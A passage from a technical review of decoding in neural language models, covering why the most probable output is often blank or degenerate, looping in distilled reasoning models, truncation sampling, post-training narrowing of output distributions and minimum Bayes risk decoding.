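| With label smoothing | −0.51 | −10.2 | −9.41 | Blank |

Smoothing made the blank slightly less probable here, but it made the full translation much less probable, because the drop applies to all 20 tokens. At these averages, the blank becomes more probable than a proper translation when the translation reaches 23 tokens without smoothing, or 19 with it. The drop of 0.11 per token is close to what Liang and colleagues predict, since the natural logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105. In the three other translation directions that Shi and colleagues tested, the drop was 0.10 or 0.11.

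Label smoothing is not the main cause of blank translations. At a beam width of 512, 43% of the German-to-English outputs were blank without it, and 52.5% were blank with it. When Liang and colleagues widened the beam from 4 to 200, their English-to-German system lost 2.8 BLEU if trained with smoothing and 2.1 if trained without it.

### One end token for every length

Without smoothing, a model that has never seen a blank translation should learn that stopping immediately is almost impossible. It is capable of learning this, since earlier work that Shi and colleagues cite found a single unit in a translation network that counted the source words and then counted off the translated ones. The probability of stopping jumped at about the point where the two counts matched.

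Shi and colleagues blame the way models represent the end of a text. At each step, the network summarizes the text so far as a list of numbers, then scores each token by comparing this summary with a fixed list for that token. Sentences of 5, 20 and 50 words all end with the same end token, so its list has to match the summaries at many different positions. As a result, it also partly matches the summary at the first position, although no training sentence ends there.

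They tested this by adding 512 end tokens to the vocabulary, one for each length. For example, a model could end a seven-token output only with the token for length seven. The token for length zero never appeared in training. Blank outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5% for German to English and from 52.5% to 2% for English to German. The log-probability of a blank German-to-English output fell from −9.41 to −30.7, or from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 20 trillion.

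The training sentences were the same in both cases, but the blank's probability was very different. This is strong evidence that the usual design creates most of the blank's excess probability, and it weakens Yoshida's suggestion that a blank is a sensible guess from data that contains truncated translations. The new end tokens were exempt from label smoothing, but smoothing accounts for only about ten percentage points of blanks. The models still had some bias toward brevity, since the German-to-English outputs were only 74% as long as the human translations.

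The same mechanism explains why blanks were rare between Chinese and Japanese, at 1% to 3% of outputs. The length of a Japanese sentence predicts the length of its Chinese translation fairly well, so the model learns to stop within a narrow range. English length predicts German length less precisely, so the model spreads its chance of stopping over more positions, including some that never occur in training. When Shi and colleagues filtered the English–German training pairs to keep only the most frequent 75% of target lengths for each source length, blanks fell from 42.5% to 20%. Keeping 50% cut them to 1%. This second experiment separates the explanations less well than the first, because the filter would also have removed truncated translations, the noise Yoshida has in mind.

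### Contexts that a model treats alike

Eikema proposes a more general source of error that does not depend on the end token. Almost every context in a training set, meaning the prompt plus the text so far, occurs only once. A useful model therefore has to represent different contexts in similar ways, so that what it learns from one also applies to the others.

Some of these groupings are wrong. Suppose the training text includes "She looked at the colorful sky" and "He repaired the old barn". A network might represent the two openings alike because "house" and "fence" have followed both elsewhere. "Sky" then gets some probability after "He repaired the old", where it makes no sense. Eikema thinks that limited network size and training techniques that discourage memorization push models to group contexts in this way. A large enough network could avoid this by memorizing its data, but it would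 be little use on new inputs.

Small errors of this kind compound over a long text. If 5% of the probability at every step goes to words that do not fit, each good 50-token text has only about one-thirteenth of the probability it should have, and each good 200-token text has about 1/28,500. A blank text has only one token, so it loses almost nothing by comparison and may become the mode even though its own probability is correct. Eikema acknowledges that misplaced probability does not always produce a bad mode. If it is spread over thousands of bad texts, a good text can still be the most probable.

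Eikema's paper contains no experiments, and he leaves it to others to look for these groupings inside trained models. Liang and colleagues' measurements offer some indirect support. For each source sentence, they added up the probabilities of the top 200 outputs of a wide beam search and checked how often the human translation was among them. With accurate probabilities, the two figures should match:

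| System | Total probability of the 200 outputs | Human translation among them |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, with label smoothing | 3.1% | 13.6% |
| English to German, without | 9.7% | 13.6% |
| English to French, with label smoothing | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| English to French, without | 9.8% | 9.4% |

Label smoothing explains most of the missing probability. Without it, the German system still gave these outputs too little probability, as Eikema would expect, but the French system gave them about the right amount.

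Nobody knows the true probabilities of sequences in real language, so it is hard to check whether learning loses the right modes. In *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021) therefore invented languages with a vocabulary of seven tokens and sequences of at most ten tokens, which allow only about 12 million sequences. They set the probability of every sequence, drew a training set, trained a recurrent network on it, and ranked all the sequences by the network's probabilities. They then measured how far down this ranking they had to go to find all of the k truly most probable sequences.

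The result depended on the language. In one language, the probabilities came from a randomly initialized network of the same kind, and at some values of k the trained model recovered the most probable sequences better than the frequencies in the training data did. In another, every sequence had an unrelated random probability, and the model and the data did equally well. In the third, which mixed regular patterns with random exceptions, the model did much worse than the data. Kulikov and colleagues consider this mixture the most realistic of the three.

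The training data came straight from the true distribution, so the loss in the mixed language is a learning error. This fits Eikema's idea that generalizing from patterns distorts the cases that break them. But some of the top sequences were hard to recover from the training data even before learning, and the languages are far simpler than real text.

### Truncation as a correction of the tail

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that nucleus sampling works because truncation removes probability that the model should never have given to tokens in the tail of the vocabulary. On the typicality view, it works because its output has about as much surprisal as human text.

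Training penalizes a model by the surprisal of each actual next token, and this penalty grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. A model that is unsure which words are impossible therefore does better to give all of them a little probability. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

P(model) = λ × P(true) + (1 − λ) × Q

where Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.9 and an exactly uniform Q, this is also the target of label smoothing, so in their account ordinary training produces a mild version of the same thing by itself.

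This mixture harms sampling more than scoring, because one unsuitable word can spoil the text that follows. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting how often they occurred together. The model alone produces locally coherent text. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, the text became gibberish as soon as a sampled word created a combination absent from the training data, because the model then had no counts from which to predict the next word.

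On this view, truncation should keep every word that the true distribution allows and remove the rest. Nucleus sampling sometimes removes words it should keep. After "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 removes every other continuation. It can therefore remove a word with a probability of up to 5%, which is far too high to come only from mixing in a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens. Locally typical sampling has the same fault, and it can also remove the most probable word, which is reasonable on the typicality view but makes no sense as a correction of the tail.

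A fixed minimum probability solves the first problem and creates another. After "The", thousands of words are plausible, and most of them have very low probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose η-sampling, which lowers the minimum when the next word is very uncertain:

η = min(ε, √ε × e⁻ʰ)

where h is the entropy of the next-token distribution, here in natural units, and ε is a constant such as 0.0009. Suppose 2,000 words are equally likely, each with a probability of 0.0005. A fixed minimum of 0.0009 would remove all of them. In the formula, e⁻ʰ is 1/2,000 and √ε is 0.03, so η is 0.000015 and all 2,000 words stay. When the next word is fairly predictable, as after "Donald", the minimum remains at 0.0009.

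Hewitt and colleagues report that people found long documents from η-sampling more plausible than those from earlier methods, and that η-sampling was better at breaking out of repetition. These results support the rule more than the theory behind it. The rule lowers its minimum probability in uncertain contexts because it assumes that models estimate probabilities better there, which they call probably their most tenuous assumption. Truncation would also improve samples from a perfect model of text full of scattered spelling mistakes, so its benefit does not prove that a model's probabilities are wrong.

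Holtzman and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. Plain samples from GPT-2 Large had more surprisal per token than human text, which would not happen if the model's probabilities were right. Scattered noise in the training documents cannot explain the difference, because the human texts came from the same collection and contain that noise too. But not every model gives unlikely tokens too much probability, since BART's sampled summaries had less surprisal per token than human ones.

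The same kind of correction can improve beam search. Liang and colleagues subtracted a small amount from every token's probability, set any negative results to zero and rescaled the rest. For English to German with a beam of 200, subtracting the amount that label smoothing adds in theory raised BLEU from 37.2 to 38.0, while subtracting 1,000 times as much raised it to 39.3. The larger amount removes every token with a probability below about 0.3%, which would rule out an immediate stop in a model like Shi and colleagues'.

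### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, often loop under greedy decoding. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine openly available models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive items of text, at least 20 times.

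Several of the models were products of distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" on text that a stronger "teacher" has written. QwQ-32B was the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 students. At temperature 0, the rates were:

| Model | Parameters | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
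| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |

A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would give the same greedy output and loop equally often. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped more than seven times as often as its teacher, so its probabilities must differ from the teacher's in ways that increase looping. Larger models within each family looped less, which suggests limited capacity causes some of the errors. The pattern was similar on a set of 198 difficult science questions.

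Most models looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more often on the easy problems, because they often found the answer and then repeated a sentence about presenting it in plain text.

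The rates depend on the definition of a loop. When Pipis and colleagues counted any 10-gram that appeared ten times as a loop, the teacher's rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the solution needed repeatedly.

### Why an easy step can beat a hard one

Pipis and colleagues explain some of the loops with a proposition. At some point in a solution, the teacher takes either the correct next step, with probability 1 − p, or an easy step such as restating the problem, with probability p. The correct step depends on the problem and is one of n possibilities. The student cannot distinguish the correct step from the other possibilities, which are all equally common in the training data.

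The best such a student can do is match the overall frequencies. It gives the easy step a probability of p and each of the n hard steps a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5,

easy step: 0.30
each hard step: 0.70 / 5 = 0.14

The teacher's most probable step is the correct one, at 0.70, while the student's is the easy one, at 0.30. With p = 0.3, the easy step becomes the student's most probable once the student confuses three or more hard steps. If the easy step leads back to the same point, a greedy student keeps taking it. The student's confusion is an exact case of the error Eikema describes, in which a model treats different contexts alike and spreads probability over the words that suit each of them.

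Lowering the temperature exaggerates the student's preference. If every step is a single token, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Perfect learner takes the correct step | Student takes the easy step | Student takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 14% |

At temperature 1, the student takes the easy step exactly as often as the teacher did in training, so it no longer loops excessively. But it still finds the correct step only 14% of the time instead of 70%, because raising the temperature doesn't teach it which step is right.

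To test whether trained transformers behave this way, Pipis and colleagues built a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a central node. Five paths run outward from the center, and one of them leads to the goal. At each node, the training examples moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the center is hard, because every other node has a single way forward. The researchers trained an 85-million-parameter transformer from scratch on two million examples.

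Under greedy decoding, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the center. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, while guessing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. At higher temperatures, its accuracy rose only to about 20%, because none of the training examples showed a wrong path being tried first, and the model returned to the same path after each reset.

In a second version, the training examples sometimes explored wrong paths. Sampling at temperature 1 then reached the goal 72% of the time, but took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. When they shortened the paths so that the correct first step was easier to learn, greedy loops almost disappeared. (These are the figures from a corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models after a reader noticed an error in how they had handled padding.)

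### Errors that recur at each similar decision

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training example followed randomly chosen paths to their ends, returning to the center after each wrong one. The model's probability for each of the five paths was typically within 0.05 of the correct value, 0.2. But it tended to favor the same paths each time it returned to the center, and greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice. The model visited its most-used path 11.8 times per test on average and reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

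Copying earlier choices, as in the self-reinforcing repetition of older models, cannot fully explain why the model's second choice persisted. Pipis and colleagues recorded this choice as well as the top one. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so it had not just appeared in the output for the model to copy. It was still the same on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with 80% for the top choice.

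Here, raising the temperature nearly fixes the problem. At every temperature tested above 0, the model reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 it took 29.6 steps on average, compared with 29.9 for the process that produced the training examples. The errors were small, so choosing randomly among nearly equal options was almost exactly what the task required. Changing the training examples to slightly favor untried paths also worked. The greedy model then never revisited a path and always reached the goal.

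Real solutions show hints of both mechanisms. In one greedy response, the smallest OpenThinker3 model had to find the probability that the last of six alphabetically sorted letter pairs contains G, but it got stuck restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. At temperature 1, it found one in 32 of the teacher's and eight of the student's.

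On another problem, the student kept deriving the same contradiction from a faulty equation. At temperature 0.7, it corrected the equation in 19 of 50 continuations, while the teacher did so in all 50. But the student later started a second loop, and when the teacher continued greedily from that point, it also looped every time. A confused context may therefore cause a model to loop even if that model would not have produced the context itself.

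These are two examples, and nobody can list every possible step in a real proof and check its probability, as one can in a graph. Response lengths give broader evidence that raising the temperature leaves some errors in place. The OpenThinker3 students largely stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote substantially longer responses than their teacher, as the graph model did when the correct step was hard to learn.

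## Whether better models close the gap

If bad modes come from learning errors, larger and better-trained models should have fewer of them. If they come from typicality or noise, better learning alone may not help. Much of the evidence fits all three explanations, because each implies more trouble on tasks with many good answers. They differ more on what would help:

| Explanation | Tasks with more valid answers | Better learning of the same data | Removing bad examples, or barring bad outputs from the search |
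|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | Larger gap | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Noise in the data | Larger gap, more so where noise is common | Gap remains | Mode becomes good |
| Learning error | Larger gap if the task is harder to learn | Gap shrinks | Removing bad examples is not enough |

A gap caused by typicality means only that samples almost never produce the mode. If noise or learning error causes the gap, the mode is also defective.

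### Tasks with one right answer

Correcting a sentence's grammar leaves less choice than translating it. Yoshida and colleagues use the example "Hello wrold.", which has essentially one correction, whereas even a short greeting has several translations. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared the two tasks using Transformers of the same design, trained without label smoothing. They measured how much valid answers vary by taking sentences that several people had translated or corrected and counting the edits needed to turn one person's answer into another's, relative to length. Translations differed more than corrections at every sentence length.

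In translation, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply, whereas quality in grammar correction levelled off at a width of about 10. Beams wider than that found the mode for every sentence in grammar correction, while a beam of 500 still missed it for more than 20% of sentences in each of the four translation directions. The correction model's modes were also not too short.

On average, the correction model gave 40% of its probability to its most probable output. An empty output would need a probability above 40% to replace such an output as the mode, so the mode is a good answer, and plain sampling would return it in two of every five draws.

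A similar pattern appeared within each task. Where people's answers varied more, the 100 most probable outputs held less of the total probability (rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.53), and greedy decoding missed the mode somewhat more often (0.18 to 0.24).

Modes are good in grammar correction, so the Transformer design does not by itself make them bad. But this result is consistent with all three explanations, because the task has low entropy, it takes a lot of noise to outweigh one dominant answer, and the task may be easier to learn. Copying the input is a serious error in translation but nearly right in grammar correction, so noise of that kind would do little visible harm.

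Word inflection has even less ambiguity. Given the German word "Bruder" (brother) and the instruction "genitive plural", a model must spell "Brüder" letter by letter. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, ran exact searches on inflection models for 90 languages. With a Transformer, the mode was never empty, and greedy decoding missed it only 0.68% of the time.

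The Transformer still gave empty outputs too much probability, though. Their average log-probability was −6.56, which is a probability of about 1 in 700 if the logarithm is natural, or some 14 times the average for the translation model MarianMT. This did no harm because the most probable inflection had an average log-probability of −0.62, or about 54%. In translation, the same overestimate would make the empty output more probable than almost any long translation.

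Forster and colleagues also tested a neural version of a hidden Markov model, an older type of sequence model. Its most probable output was empty in 2.03% of cases overall, but the rate depended heavily on the amount of training data. It was 0.0002% for languages with at least 10,000 training examples and 8.65% for those with fewer than 1,000. For Zarma, which had 56 examples, it was 81.25%.

These failures are hard to explain without a learning error. A word nearly always has one correct form, however few examples a model has seen, so the task's entropy cannot be the cause. Noise in the data should have affected the Transformer too, yet it had no empty modes even in the languages with little data. Forster and colleagues suggest that bad modes in translation could come from ambiguity or from too little training data for such a large space of outputs, but say their results cannot show which.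 They add that if data is the problem, translation might need more than anyone could collect.

### Hiding part of the input

Translation and inflection differ in much more than the number of valid answers, so Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, gradually changed one task into another. They took more than 200,000 sentence pairs each for German to English and Chinese to English from transcribed TED talks, and removed pairs in which the translation copied the source. They cut every source sentence to a fixed percentage of its length, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and left the English sentences whole. For each percentage, they trained separate models with the same architecture. A model given the whole source translates it, one given 10% generates most of the sentence without a source for it, and one given nothing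 writes a sentence from scratch.

With the full source sentence, beam search output was no more repetitive than human translations. Repetition increased steadily as the model received less of the source. For example, beam search with k = 4 translated a sentence about the life expectancy of a child born in New Delhi almost perfectly when the model received all of it, but produced "a child" eight times, separated by commas, when the model received only 10%.

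Outputs also strayed further from the right length as the source shrank. Greedy outputs became far too long, and wide-beam outputs became far too short. The short outputs surprised Riley and Chiang, because researchers mostly report them in translation, not in open-ended writing. They suggest that the problem may go unnoticed in open-ended tasks because people rarely use beam search for them. With plain sampling, repetition matched the human level and length was very nearly right over 1,000 samples per sentence.

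The English sentences, and therefore any noise in them, were the same at every percentage. Having more possible answers was enough to make beam search output worse, as typicality and noise both imply. But TED speakers presumably do not say "a child" eight times in a row, so a perfect model would give such a sentence almost no probability. This suggests that the loop comes from a learning error.

Entropy also isn't a full explanation, since training with label smoothing raised the models' entropy at every percentage but barely changed the length or repetitiveness of beam search output. This is possibly because smoothing gives probability to words that make no sense in context, whereas hiding the source gives it to sensible alternatives. These results come from beam search, not exact search, and Shi and colleagues did find more blanks with smoothing at a beam size of 512.

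Riley and Chiang think the simplest explanation may be that their models did not use context well enough. They compare these models with one that ignores context and gives each token the same probability at every step. If "the" always has 6%, the end token 5%, and every other word less, greedy decoding would write "the" forever. The mode would be the empty text, at 5%, because even "the" followed by the end token has a probability of only 0.3%. Random samples would be a jumble of words. All three failures can occur without noise, and a model that used context better would have less of each.

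### More data and more capacity

Kulikov and colleagues also used their invented languages to find the stages at which the most probable sequences were lost. Some of the loss occurred before any learning, because in the language that mixed regular patterns with random exceptions, a training set of 100,000 sequences poorly reflected which sequences were truly most probable. This loss shrank as the training set grew toward 10 million sequences, nearly as many as the language allows, but no dataset of real text could cover its language so fully.

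In the mixed language, when the model was trained on 500,000 sequences, a beam search that returned 500 outputs found more of the model's own top sequences than of the true top sequences. When the model was trained on 5 million, the search found more of the true ones. Better beam search output therefore does not prove that the model's mode has improved as much.

Perfect learning would not always close the gap either. Kulikov and colleagues built a language from a randomly initialized network, and its most probable sequences were generally the shortest, even though there was no noise and nothing had yet been learned. A model that matched this language exactly would have the same most probable sequences.

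There is little evidence from real models. The most probable output was empty about half as often for Stahlberg and Byrne's big Transformer as for their base model, and larger student models looped less than smaller ones, as expected if looping is a learning error. Eikema nevertheless concluded in 2024, from searches by Yoshida and colleagues, that larger models and datasets had not yet made the most probable outputs good. However, LLaMA-7B, one of the models searched, was not trained to answer requests, so it is not a clean test of size. Nobody appears to have run exact searches on models of many sizes with the same training data and open-ended task.

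### How post-training narrows the choice

Post-training changes the distribution more than most increases in size do. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average uncertainty:

B = 2^(H/N)

H is the entropy of the whole output in bits, and N is its length in tokens. The estimates of B use 50 outputs per prompt, generated at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Because nucleus sampling removes the tail, the values are lower than plain sampling would give.

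In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the base models had branching factors roughly two to five times those of the post-trained versions. At the start of an output, the gap could be as large as 12 versus 1.2. On tasks ranging from exam questions to stories, post-training affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

By a rough calculation, a typical 50-token answer has a surprisal of about 179 bits at a branching factor of 12, but about 13 bits at 1.2. The lower figure is roughly the average surprisal of an empty answer from LLaMA-7B. A full answer could then be about as probable as an empty one, even if post-training had not made empty answers less probable. In Alpaca and Guanaco, empty answers also became less probable.

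The narrowing comes from more than one stage of training. In one public series of models, the branching factor for stories fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Preference training then lowered it to about 2.17 with either of two common methods. In another family, OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop at 7 billion parameters (42.3%, against 20.5% for preference training), but preference training caused the larger drop at 13 billion (25.6%, against 14.9%).

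Yang and colleagues propose that the base model already contains sequences with few plausible next tokens, and that post-training steers outputs onto them with openings such as "Sure". To test this, they let the base model Llama-3-70B write most of each answer. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped after them. A few words were therefore enough to narrow the base model's choices without changing its parameters.

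The branching factor also tends to fall as an output gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the opening text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. A low value late in an answer may therefore reflect the text already written as well as the model's training.

### A better mode or only less variety

Users notice lower entropy when a chatbot gives nearly the same answer to every request for a joke or a story, which researchers call mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace it to the people who supply the preference data, who tend to favor familiar text. According to the summary of this finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model already assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are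 equally correct. Because the raters share this bias, collecting more ratings does not remove it.

The effect this bias would have can be derived from the usual objective of preference training, which maximizes a reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. Suppose the reward includes a familiarity bonus of α × log P, where P is the original probability of the whole answer. Leaving aside real differences in quality, the best solution raises each P to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. Because the power is above 1, probable answers gain and improbable ones lose, but their order stays the same, so familiarity alone makes the mode more common without changing which answer it is.

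Suppose a base model returns a blank 2% of the time and one conventional answer 1.5% of the time, with the rest split evenly among 193 other good answers. With a power of 5, the probabilities become:

| Output | Base model | Familiarity bonus only | Familiarity bonus, and raters reject blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 2% | 70% | 0% |
| Conventional answer | 1.5% | 17% | 56% |
| The other 193 answers together | 96.5% | 13% | 44% |

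In the last column, the mode has changed from a blank to a good answer, which now appears in more than half the samples. Rejecting blanks improved the mode. The familiarity bonus only reduced variety, and without the raters' judgment it would have made blanks the usual output. A fall in entropy alone doesn't show which of these changes occurred, so it is necessary to look at the mode. The most probable outputs of Alpaca and Guanaco are mostly respectable, which is evidence of real improvement, but Alpaca also learned its "nooutput" tag from its post-training examples.

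A model can have lower entropy without having too little variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that a model's outputs can be less or more varied than the target texts, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning on examples can bring their variety closer to the target in both cases. Some of the drop in entropy that Yang and colleagues measured after supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from the model accurately learning a narrower kind of text.

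Prompting can also recover some of the missing variety. In Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers with their probabilities in a single output. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for all the answers works about as well or better. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the best plain request when it could give up to 100 answers, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A plain request in the same format as that prompt reached only 76.3%, so the format seems to matter more than the stated probabilities.

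### What would count against each explanation

Typicality explains why samples rarely hit the mode when a task has many answers and often hit it in grammar correction. This explanation is close to a mathematical fact, so experiments on language models are unlikely to overturn it. The further claim that text reads well because its surprisal is near the entropy is easier to test. Fluent, highly probable text that people rate as well as ordinary samples would be evidence against it, and the well-rated beam search summaries already are.

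Noisy training data can make a rare defect the mode when all its instances are alike, as Ott and colleagues showed with copied sentences. If a model had a defective mode even though its training data contained nothing resembling the defect, that would be evidence against noise as the cause. Shi and colleagues came close to testing this with filtered data, but truncated translations may have remained. A stronger test would remove those too, keep the usual single end token, and search again for the most probable output. If that output were blank just as often, noise could not be causing the blanks.

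Learning error best explains the empty inflections in Zarma and why blank translations nearly disappeared when Shi and colleagues gave each length its own end token. This explanation would be weaker if larger models, trained on the same clean text, predicted new text better but had defective modes just as often. If they had defective modes less often, that would be evidence against noise and typicality as the main causes of those defects. Exact search already works on models with 7 billion parameters, so researchers could run this comparison at least up to that size.

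## Whether high-probability outputs are worth seeking

Knowing that the most probable output is bad is not enough to tell whether people should prefer more probable outputs to less probable ones. Eikema and Aziz argue that a translation system should draw on many random samples instead of looking for the most probable translation. Karan and Du report that language models solve more maths and programming problems when a sampler steers them toward answers with a high overall probability.

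### Choosing the translation that most resembles the others

For each language pair, Eikema and Aziz held back 6,000 sentence pairs from training and compared the human translations with the model's random samples and beam search output. The samples were about the right length, and in most cases their words and word order were nearly as typical of the training data as those of the human translations. Beam search output was usually too short and resembled the training data least. A model can therefore learn translation reasonably well overall even when its most probable translations are poor.

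Random sampling often rarely produces even the beam search translation. Among 1,000 samples per sentence, it appeared at least once for 54% to 92% of the held-back sentences, but for only 5% to 8% of Nepali and Sinhala test sentences from other sources. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translations have so little probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary". Yoshida agrees that people should judge a model by its whole distribution, but asks what makes modes bad and whether searching for probable outputs can still be useful. For example, his fixed-length searches found good outputs with tiny probabilities.

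The alternative that Eikema and Aziz favor is minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from speech recognition and statistical translation. It picks the candidate h with the highest expected score:

argmax Σ P(y | x) × u(y, h)

The sum runs over all translations y, and u(y, h) measures how good h would be if y were the correct translation. Suppose a model gives probability to only three outputs, and u is the share of words that two outputs have in common:

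| Candidate | Probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| (blank) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The bombing killed four people | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| The blast killed four people | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The two full sentences share four of their five words, so each scores 0.8 when the other is correct. "The bombing killed four people" gets 0.35 from the case where it is correct and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 from the case where the other sentence is correct. The blank is the most probable output, but it scores 0 when either sentence is correct.

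If u were 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, each candidate's expected score would equal its probability, and the blank would score highest. Searching for the mode is thus a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding that gives no credit for near misses. That makes sense for labeling a photograph, but people don't usually grade translations that way.

Since no one can sum over every possible translation, Eikema and Aziz drew 30 plain samples per sentence and used each one both as a candidate and as a possible correct answer, which takes 900 comparisons. They used METEOR, an automatic similarity measure, as u. The last column gives the score of the best of the 30 samples, chosen with the human translation in hand:

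| Test sentences | One sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German and English, held back from training | 18.6 | 23.1 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| German and English, news | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, held back from training | 29.5 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, other sources | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding beat beam search on average where training data was scarce and lost where it was plentiful. On the Nepali and Sinhala sentences from other sources, the whole gain came from translating out of English, and beam search was slightly ahead when translating into English. The comparison also favors minimum Bayes risk decoding because METEOR was used both to choose its translations and to grade them. The last column is better evidence of the samples' quality, since a set of 30 usually contained a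 better translation than the beam search output.

Rare defects do little harm here because few other samples resemble them, but common ones can do more because identical bad outputs raise one another's scores. In the three-candidate example, the blank would be selected once its probability passed about 48%.

### The likelihood trap

A wide range of probabilities lies between random samples and the mode. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how human ratings change across this range. They gave a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 the first 20 words of a text and had it write exactly 30 more tokens, so that differences in length could not affect the result. They then selected 100 continuations with widely differing probabilities and had 146 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test rate them on a five-point scale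 from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.1 and then fell, a decline Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. Assuming natural logarithms, the turning point is 84 bits, or 2.8 bits per token. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was reasonable, while one at −14 soon began copying the prompt. A continuation of a different prompt had a log-probability of −229 and was gibberish.

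The turning point is approximate, because each value on the curve averages five continuations and the raters often disagreed. Still, text at that point is more probable than ordinary writing, for which Holtzman and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per token with a GPT-2 of the same size. The two studies used different texts, but together they suggest that people like text somewhat more probable than human writing and dislike text that is much more probable.

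Texts with the same total probability can differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues also paired continuations that had equal total probability, one from plain sampling and one from sampling at temperature 0.7. Raters clearly preferred the ones sampled at 0.7, possibly because a plain sample can reach the same total with a few bizarre words among many predictable ones, and a low temperature makes such words rare.

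### Sharpening every step or the whole sequence

To sharpen a distribution is to make its probable outputs more probable still. Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. The other option is to raise the probability of every complete sequence to a power α above 1 and rescale once, which gives the power distribution:

P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over all sequences y′. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability before rescaling, so one might expect it to match a power of 2. The earlier toy model, with three possible sequences, shows that it does not:

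| Sequence | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| ba | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| bb | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Samples from the power distribution start with "a" 57% of the time, while samples at temperature 0.5 do so only 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature here makes the most probable sequence rarer than it is under plain sampling.

The difference comes from the order of two operations. At the first token, temperature adds up the probabilities of everything that can follow b and then squares the total, while the power distribution squares each sequence first and then adds:

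temperature: (0.275 + 0.275)² = 0.303
power: 0.275² + 0.275² = 0.151

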